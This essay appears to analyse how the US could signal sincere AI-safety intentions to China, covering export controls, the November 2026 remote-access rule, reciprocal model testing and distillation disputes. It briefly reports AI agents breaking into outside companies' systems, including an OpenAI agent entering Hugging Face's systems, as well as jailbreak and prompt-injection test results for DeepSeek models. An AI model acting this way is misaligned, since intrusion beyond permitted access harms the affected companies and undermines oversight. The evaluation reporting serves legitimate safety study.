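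Few public estimates of compliance costs exist. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. A developer that monitored everything on a fixed computing budget would therefore have about 17% less computing power for the work itself. The real loss should be lower, because developers do not need to monitor everything so closely.

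Lost sales could be larger. As an illustration, if a developer earned $50 billion a year and a new model would have raised that by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost it about $410 million. Some customers might also switch to a Chinese model, since Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

But many safety rules would burden the leading companies very little. OpenAI says that some of its internal practices already go beyond current legal requirements. It also says, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A law requiring what the leaders already do might mostly burden their smaller competitors. Stronger security would even help the leaders by making their model weights harder to steal.

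China's experience also suggests that a country can regulate AI without giving up much. Its government requires developers to register and test models, and Sheehan argues that its rules have not dramatically slowed innovation. This weakens the case against American regulation, but it also makes regulation a less convincing signal, because even a government seeking containment would accept a rule that barely held back its own developers.

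Sharing safety research would probably work better as a signal. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control. It sees possible benefits even if only the US publishes, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open models safer. Sheehan suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing with an adversary. A government that cared only about its lead would object to the 2% gain in capability, so sharing the technique would suggest that the US also cares about safety. Sharing one technique would be a weak signal, but a requirement to publish such research regularly would be a stronger one.

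### How easily the US could undo a limit

Chinese officials also have to consider whether the next president would keep the limit. Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

International agreements have not been much safer. In 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the US in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The Obama administration had treated the deal as a political commitment, which is weaker than a legally binding agreement. Trump left even though the United Nations Security Council had endorsed the deal. China was a party to it, so Chinese officials saw this at first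 hand.

| Form | What the US needs to adopt it | How the US can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's signature | The same or a later president revokes it |
| Executive agreement | The president's consent, sometimes with approval from Congress | A president can usually withdraw |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Congress has to pass another law, unless a court strikes the statute down |
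| Treaty | Consent of two-thirds of the Senate, then ratification by the president | In practice, presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate |

A treaty is the hardest of these to adopt but may be easier to leave than a statute. President George W. Bush took the US out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking Congress, after giving six months' notice. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a president may do this alone. Congress can try to prevent it, as it did in 2023 with a law barring the president from leaving NATO without approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate.

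Statutes have their own weakness because they depend on the president to enforce them. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. When the deadline arrived in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept extending that instruction through the year. This suited ByteDance, but a president could also decline to enforce an AI law. Congress could reduce the risk by letting states or private citizens sue developers that break the limit.

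The most durable American commitment would probably be a treaty with its own withdrawal rule, backed by a statute, but it is also the least likely to pass. A statute alone would be more realistic. It would make reversing the commitment slower and more visible, even if a future president did not share the intentions of the one who signed it.

### If China raced on

One objection is that China would welcome an American limit and keep developing its own AI. Its leaders might be convinced that the US was sincere and still see a chance to take the lead, because correcting a mistaken belief about American motives would not remove China's own reasons to compete.

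An expiry date would limit the loss. If a rule slowed American progress by 10% and expired after six months, the US would lose about 18 days, roughly a fifth of a 93-day lead. Congress could then renew the rule if Chinese developers had taken a comparable step, such as testing their models before releasing the weights. The US would still act first, because the initial six-month limit would not depend on what China did.

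The US would have an advantage in judging China's response, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models and American researchers can download and test them. Chinese researchers can't do this with closed American models. The US would quickly notice if an open Chinese model exceeded an agreed ceiling, though it might miss one that stayed private.

However, expiry dates weaken the signal. A government seeking containment could accept an 18-day loss, collect whatever China offered in return and let the rule lapse. Small steps have the same problem if such a government would lose too little by taking them.

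The limit would work better if it were easy to end when China ignored it but hard to end for any other reason. Congress could name the grounds for ending it early, such as a Chinese release above the ceiling, and require the government to publish its evidence. If the president alone could decide whether China had responded, a president who wanted to escape the limit could claim that it had not.

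## Export controls: their stated reasons, scope and timing

A limit on American developers would leave in place the chip controls, which Chinese officials have complained about for longer than anything else in AI policy. The US government could change the reasons it gives for the controls, what they cover or when it announces new ones. Each would be easier than passing a law on frontier AI, because BIS can amend its rules without Congress.

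### What officials have said the controls are for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the aim in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

BIS issued the first broad controls three weeks later and gave narrower reasons. According to Kot's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, the Commerce Department argued that the restricted items were helping China to modernise its armed forces and develop weapons of mass destruction. For instance, the Chinese military used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also cited human rights abuses. All of these fears are about what the Chinese government might do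 with AI, not about AI escaping human control.

Officials also gave assurances about US intentions. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in November 2022 that the US was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. Sullivan promised "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. BIS expanded the controls in October 2023.

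Kot attributes the breadth of the controls to the difficulty of telling civilian buyers from military ones. Since the 1990s the US had approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. As Xi tied Chinese companies more closely to the state and the armed forces, American officials lost confidence that they could make this distinction, and they moved to restrictions on the whole country. This plausibly explains how a government worried only about the Chinese military could end up restricting Chinese civilian companies too. But it does little to reassure those companies, and a government that wanted to hold back China's economy would have given the same explanation.

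The Biden administration came closest to giving a safety reason for export controls in January 2025, with its diffusion rule. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips and introduced the first controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025)). The controls on weights would have made it harder for a hostile government or criminal group to obtain a dangerous model, but the rule exempted open-weight models.

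The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 after protests from industry and allied governments. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS therefore never enforced that category, the part of the export rules that most resembled a safety measure.

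BIS enforced its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the US, and the models went off the market because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that BIS acted after another company said it had gotten around Mythos's safeguards. The order is secret and the facts are disputed. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and one report said officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access.

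The US government soon lifted the restrictions. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that officials had overstated the danger and made the US look like an unreliable supplier. In July the Chinese government was considering export controls on its own AI models, according to Reuters. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the report to growing worry in Beijing about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks. The American order applied to every foreign country and cost an American company sales, which may have made it easier for China to take seriously as a safety measure. China could also have had commercial reasons to keep its best models at home.

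| Measure | Main official reasons | Is AI safety one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, human rights | No |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors | Partly, as protection against misuse and theft |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | National security, after a reported failure of safeguards | Partly, as protection against misuse |
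| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Stopping Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls | Not in BIS's announcement |

### The case that chip controls are safety policy

The claim that chip controls make AI safer comes mostly from companies and advocates. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* calls Anthropic the most notable supporter of using export controls to preserve American leadership. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years that they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

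Some officials may have had similar reasons in private. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a Wired report that traces the 2022 controls to a small group of researchers and officials. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. His background makes it harder for American officials to insist that safety had nothing to do with the controls, but it doesn't show why the government adopted them.

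The strongest case for export controls starts with the time a lead gives developers to be cautious. A developer three months ahead of its Chinese rivals has room for a pause like OpenAI's in September, while one only a week ahead would be much more tempted to carry on. Controls also limit how many developers can build the most dangerous models, which matters particularly with Chinese developers because many of them publish their weights. Finally, chips are physical objects that governments can count, so a government that knows where they are has a way to enforce a future agreement on AI.

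Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* adds that controls and cooperation can coexist. It compares AI with nuclear technology, where governments try to prevent the spread of weapons while working together on power station safety. It also suggests that different people should handle controls and cooperation, so that Chinese experts who distrust the officials behind the controls can still work with independent American researchers.

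Amodei's argument works only if somebody uses the buffer for safety. No American law requires developers to slow down when they are far enough ahead, and Trump has said that he won't be putting on the brakes. Without such a requirement, the controls may just give American companies more time to extend their lead. The case for calling the controls safety policy would be much stronger if Congress passed one of the limits on American developers described above, because the US would then be using some of its lead as Amodei recommends.

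It is also unclear how much the controls have delayed Chinese AI development. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during more than three years of restrictions, and that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper, open models. On OpenRouter, a platform that lets customers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of use in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips. The US still has far more AI computing power than China, and the controls are probably one reason.

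Silicon Ranch concedes the more basic problem that people in both countries may agree it's safer if few can build powerful AI, yet disagree about who those few should be. American researchers tend to assume that it should be the US, perhaps with other democracies. The essay also admits that it is unclear why safety would require limiting Chinese frontier models, since current models seem well below a dangerous level. That point is less convincing after a year in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. But the problem of who should build powerful AI remains, because a Chinese official could accept every safety argument for controlling chips without accepting that Americans should control them.

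The design of the controls also counts against the safety argument. The American rules depend mostly on where a buyer has its headquarters, whereas rules written to prevent accidents would let through buyers with good safeguards. A Chinese developer that tested its models more thoroughly than any American company would get no easier access to chips, while a careless American company needs no export licence to buy them for use at home. I still expect the controls to have some safety benefit.

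### Leaving safety out of the justification

Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Americans should stop calling export controls AI safety. According to Silicon Ranch's essay replying to her, she objects that American researchers keep describing work on chip controls to Chinese colleagues as a shared safety project, and that some even expect those colleagues to help. She argues that this makes the Chinese colleagues more suspicious of other safety work.

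This would be a small change for the US government, since its official reasons for the chip controls already have little to do with AI safety. Officials could not stop Amodei from making his case in public. They would mainly have to avoid adopting the advocates' arguments and keep chip controls off the list of safety measures they bring to talks with China.

A government seeking containment would lose nothing by admitting that its chip controls are about military power and competition, and might prefer to. Such an admission alone should therefore not change Chinese officials' view of American motives.

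If American officials use the word "safety" for measures that mainly hurt China, Chinese officials will reasonably discount it everywhere else. Keeping the word for measures that also bind American companies, or that protect both countries, would give Chinese officials some reason to believe it again when American officials later propose something that really is about safety.

Officials could lose support for export controls if they defended them only as a way to compete. Silicon Ranch describes the controls' supporters as a mixture of safety researchers, people who want to protect American business, and people who see China as an enemy, and some of the safety researchers might stop supporting them. Allied companies lose sales when their governments match American controls, and some of those governments may find it easier to defend the policy as preventing dangerous AI than as preserving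 an American lead.

Leaving safety out of the stated reasons for the controls could be dishonest, and I find this objection the hardest to dismiss. Some American officials may sincerely believe that the controls allow more time for work on safety. If they hid this, Chinese officials would probably find out, because so many of the arguments are in print, and the omission would look like one more deception. It would be better for these American officials to say that the controls have several purposes, name the ones each rule serves, and admit when one of them is to hold back Chinese developers. These would still be only statements, but China could compare them with what each rule does.

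### The rule of November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and let Chinese developers use them from China. But shipping the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad had required a licence since November 2023, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)).

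The new rule restricts the renting of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

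According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts several data centres as one if their owner links them to share work. The rule also covers changes of use, such as when a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later takes on Chinese ones. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

This threshold is very low compared with those in safety laws. At 40% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H200s would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. BIS reasonably answers that if the threshold were higher, a Chinese developer could rent a little computing power from each of many unconnected data centres. Still, the rule will affect many companies that are nowhere near training a frontier model. The exemption for recommendation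 systems used by online shops and social media companies is one of the few parts of the rule that depend on what a Chinese customer does with the computing power.

The rule's other main part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

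In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in other countries, and that sensitive technology must not threaten American national security. It did not mention AI safety. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a blunter passage from the rule itself, in which BIS expects to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The passage covers civilian models as well as military ones, which is hard to reconcile with Yellen's assurance in 2023, and a Chinese official looking for evidence of containment would need little other evidence.

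BIS announced the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The timing seems to have had more to do with a scandal at home than with the trip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

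BIS also said, very unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is one of the main American negotiators in the AI talks with China. Silicon Ranch recommends that different people handle controls and cooperation, but the Treasury was responsible for both in the same week.

### Chips that China can buy but mostly doesn't

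The US allows some chip sales to China. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Each approved customer could reportedly buy up to 75,000 H200s. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the US for testing, which made Chinese officials more worried about tampering and backdoors, according to Fudan University.

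One such order would contain about a hundred times as much computing power as the threshold in the November rule. A government would not offer this if it were determined to deny China computing power, or if its main fear were an accident with a Chinese frontier model. Money and lobbying explain the offer better. In 2025, Huang had already personally persuaded Trump to drop a ban on selling the weaker H20 chip to China, according to Phenomenal World (2025). He argued that the US was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none.

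That argument helps to explain why Chinese buyers have ordered so few H200s. If the US sells chips to keep China dependent, it makes sense for China to refuse them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese government discouraged its developers from buying the H200 so that they would buy Chinese chips, even though the ones available were worse. They take this as a sign that China is not racing towards advanced AI at any cost. It could equally mean that Chinese leaders are willing to accept slower progress now to be safe from American controls later. Either way, China may not see an offer of more chips as goodwill.

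### Holding back new restrictions before talks

Following Xiao's advice and announcing no new restrictions just before talks would require the smallest sacrifice of the possible changes. The US would have given up almost nothing by doing this in November. Data centres already had 90 days to comply with the main restriction, so BIS could have published the rule a week after the Shenzhen meeting and shortened that period by a week.

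Pausing new restrictions before every summit would have greater drawbacks than doing so once. BIS published expanded chip controls on 25 October 2023, three weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. On 29 September 2025, a month before Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a company on the Entity List. If the presidents met four times in a year, as in 2026, a 30-day pause before each meeting would rule out new restrictions for up to a third of the year. Chinese buyers would know when they could stock up without facing new restrictions. Members of Congress who oppose delay could also cite Megaspeed, whose deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, as an example of what can happen when BIS waits.

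A government seeking containment would readily copy this signal, since it would only have to wait a few weeks. China would therefore learn little from the US holding back, but could learn more from a new restriction just before the talks. Suppose a sincere government would hold back with probability 0.9 and one seeking containment with probability 0.7. If China initially puts the probability that the US is sincere at 0.2, holding back should raise it to about 0.24, while a new restriction should lower it to about 0.08. These numbers are only illustrative, but Xiao's advice could be worth following to avoid losing trust, even though it would win the US little.

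The US would have to announce the practice in advance. If Lutnick did delay restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with China, Chinese officials had no way to know at the time, so the delay let chips through without earning the US any goodwill.

Restraint also has a practical rationale, since badly timed restrictions can give the other side something to retaliate against just as the talks begin. Ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced new export controls, including on rare earths, with an ownership rule similar to the American one, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*.

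### Publishing limits on the controls

BIS could also publish a limit on what it will control and why. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with CCTV published conditions for the September talks, which also called for both sides to jointly draw a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". The US is unlikely to give China a say over American export rules, but it could make that distinction itself and publish it.

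Hoefer points out that the government already tests what AI models can do but has never published which results lead to which restrictions. He describes two possible standards. Officials could restrict a model only if it gave an adversary abilities not already available elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models were easy to get. The second standard is simpler to apply and may be safer, since nobody can take back an ability after it has spread. But almost any frontier model has some sensitive ability, so this standard would hardly limit the government. The first would be more reassuring, because officials would have to lift a restriction once comparable models were widely available.

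A published limit is harder to set for chips because the same chip can train a model for medicine or for weapons. The US restricted the whole country because officials could not tell how a Chinese buyer would use the chips, and a limit based on use would have the same problem. A limit based on performance would be easier to check, but companies design chips to fall just under such limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. The limit would also need regular updates as chips improve, and each update would give BIS a chance to tighten it.

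Whether a government seeking containment would also publish a limit on its export controls depends on where the limit is. It would lose nothing by publishing one that already restricted everything Chinese developers needed to compete. It would object to one that restricted only identifiable military users and the very largest training runs, and left Chinese companies free to rent enough computing power for large commercial models. Critics in Congress would object for the same reason. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China.

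The limit would also have to be difficult to change. Sullivan's "small yard" was a promise to limit the controls, and BIS expanded them within months. BIS put the November rule into force without consulting the public first, and will accept comments on it until 19 January 2027. A promise from BIS to give 60 days' notice before expanding the controls would constrain it a little. A statute would constrain it more, but most members of Congress who write bills about chips want stricter controls.

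### Chips for safety

Easing the chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments would be the hardest of these signals to fake, because a government seeking containment would be giving China the computing power it most wanted to withhold. Singer, however, rejects such a "chips for safety" deal, and also thinks a grand bargain to end the competition in AI is neither realistic nor desirable.

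The idea has a nuclear precedent. *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for negotiating AI safety. Countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors could check most of what happened to the nuclear material, but finding a chip in the right building would not show what it had been computing.

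The exchange would also be uneven over time, because chips work for years after delivery, while China could abandon a safety promise the following month. The US could sell in small batches and stop if China broke its word, but it could not get back the chips it had already sold. Trading chips for safety measures would also give China's government a reason to delay measures it wanted anyway until the US offered chips for them.

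Chinese leaders may not want the deal. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were notably absent from the discussions at the Beijing summit in May, partly because China had become less anxious for relief as it built up its own chip industry. The weak orders for the H200 also suggest limited interest, although China might be keener on better chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a Chatham House comment republished by Wired-Gov, argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. China will offer less to have the controls lifted if they do less to hold it back.

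American officials have often said, as they did in Geneva, that national security controls are not up for negotiation, but the US has relaxed some of them in exchange for minerals and money. In November 2025, after trade talks between Trump and Xi, the US suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its new restrictions on rare earths (Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*). The US also allowed H20 sales after lobbying by Nvidia, and it takes a share of the revenue from the H200. It has not yet relaxed controls for the sake of safety, so a Chinese official could fairly conclude that the US cares less about safety than about minerals or money.

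Renting out computing power could make such a deal less risky. Silicon Ranch suggests that the US stop selling chips to China altogether but give Chinese companies broad access to computing power in the cloud, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The US could then cut off a customer that broke the rules, which it can't do once the chips are in China. The owner of a data centre also knows who is renting and how much, so it could tell a small company's use from a frontier training run more easily than a chip exporter can.

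China would have reasons to refuse access to American computers under American supervision. If Chinese officials fear backdoors in chips that have passed through an American laboratory, they are unlikely to want to train their best models on those computers. Access that the US can withdraw at any time is also a weaker signal, since a government seeking containment could offer it, wait until Chinese developers relied on it, and then cut them off. A multi-year contract with a neutral host and published grounds for ending it would reduce the fear of being cut off, but the US would give up some control.

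The November rule did the opposite by restricting chip rentals while leaving H200 sales open to case-by-case approval. BIS can still grant licences under the rule. It could start by approving data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies for work well below the scale of frontier training, and publish the conditions for approval, before either government has to agree to a larger exchange.

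## Letting each side test the other's models

Under reciprocal model access, each country lets the other's evaluators test its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or dangerous behaviour, such as evading an operator's control. Chinese officials could use the results to judge how dangerous American models are. Chip rules affect what Chinese developers can build, but they don't give officials that information.

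American evaluators can already download and test most leading Chinese models, while Chinese evaluators need a company's permission, or a way around its refusal, to test the leading American ones. An agreement to give both sides equal access would therefore require the US to give up much more than China. That makes it hard to win support for the agreement in Washington, but it is also why China could learn something about American intentions from the offer.

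### How American officials test Chinese models

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it published its evaluations of Chinese models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. They did not use Z.ai's online service, so the company could not refuse or observe the test. To rule out mistakes in their set-up, they first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores.

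CAISI tested the American models in the same report through cloud services. When it measured their abilities, it used versions without the outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't get these versions.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, described an earlier evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In 2025, the centre tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

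These findings are useful to anyone who cares about safety. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced them with the words "American AI dominates". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer could accept every number and still see the testing as part of the competition.

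Some of the numbers are also hard for Chinese experts to check. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which is good practice, but some of those tests were not public. Keeping them secret stops developers from training on the questions, but it also means DeepSeek can't repeat the tests.

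Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. The table shows one finding from each evaluation.

| Date | Chinese model | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | NIST |
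| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release | CAISI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the frontier | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model released 6 months earlier, or 4 months earlier in hacking | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | UK AISI and CAISI |

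After Kimi K3's release, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry criticised such proposals as double standards and AI hegemonism, according to Xiao. The ministry objected to the sanctions, not to the test results.

### What open weights don't show

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment between those dates. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Even an 11-day delay in publishing the weights therefore limited what the American evaluators could test.

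Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while security partners it had vetted tested it for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Chinese developers can close a model at any time, and their government may make them do so.

Evaluators also cannot learn about a company's unreleased models from downloaded weights. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems used an unreleased prototype, and American evaluators would have no way to find a similar prototype in China. They cannot see the records of how a company trained a model, what went wrong along the way, or how it monitors the agents its own staff use.

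In return for access to closed American models, the US could ask for tests of Chinese models before release or reports on accidents during training. Members of Congress might find that exchange easier to accept than one-sided access. It would be a weaker signal because the US would get more for what it gave up, but American officials would also learn something about China's intentions from its answer.

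### Exchanging test methods

The least demanding option is for each government to explain its testing methods without giving the other access to any model. It would describe how it writes test questions, how hard its evaluators try to bring out a model's capabilities, and what result it would consider dangerous.

The Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends regular exchanges of this kind between technical experts, rather than a negotiation in which the governments trade concessions. Xiao goes somewhat further and proposes that the two countries form a joint technical working group and gradually align their evaluation methods.

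Subjects for these tests are fairly easy to find. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, including shared concerns about unreliable systems and a lack of transparency. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

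Companies would risk little in such an exchange. The main danger is that evaluators would give away their test questions along with their method, which would let developers train on the questions. The two governments could avoid this by both testing a model that is already public. If American and Chinese evaluators each tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and one put it two months behind the frontier while the other put it eight months behind, they could work out why they disagreed without revealing anything about a closed model.

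Exchanging methods would be sensible but would reveal little about American motives. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government seeking containment would want that insight too. But if the US refused even to exchange methods, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that it cared about shared risks.

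In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share testing practices, which would be an exchange of this kind. He also said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting whether officials compared test methods there.

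### Ordinary accounts and the dispute over copying

Chinese evaluators could question an American model through an ordinary customer account. Researchers call this black-box access, because the tester cannot see the model's inner workings. It shows how the public version behaves and which requests it refuses. But a model that passes may still be dangerous, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results therefore depend heavily on the tester's technique.

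American developers mainly fear distillation, which means training other models on their models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

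This account comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation and uses it to argue for the chip controls. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they extract from American models, and that they need advanced chips to extract it at scale. Linking the accusation to chip controls makes it harder for Chinese officials to see a refusal of access as a safety measure.

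Official evaluators would need far fewer exchanges. ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark CAISI used, has 41 tasks. CAISI limited one of its tests to 300 turns per task. With that limit, a full run of ExploitBench would take at most 12,300 exchanges, less than 0.1% of the 16 million Anthropic counted. Anthropic detects distillation partly by its volume and repetition, so it could monitor one named account with a fixed allowance much more easily than thousands of fraudulent ones.

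Chinese developers already use Western models through resellers, so a government seeking containment would lose little by letting a Chinese institute open ordinary accounts. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because it would often come from a company rather than the government. Anthropic doesn't sell its models in China, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. But in July the US government was still restricting the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users, so both officials and Anthropic would have had to agree to let Chinese evaluators test it.

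#### The alleged backdoor in Claude Code

China's best-known official finding about an American AI product concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 8 July 2026, a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned that a "security backdoor" in the tool could send users' locations and identifying information to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).

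A Reddit user had found the code first. Since April, Claude Code had been checking whether users who connected through a proxy had their computer set to a Chinese time zone, or whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese domain or AI developer. It signalled the result by changing the date format and swapping one apostrophe for another in the text it sent to Claude, differences that users could not see. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee called this an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, and said the company was removing the code.

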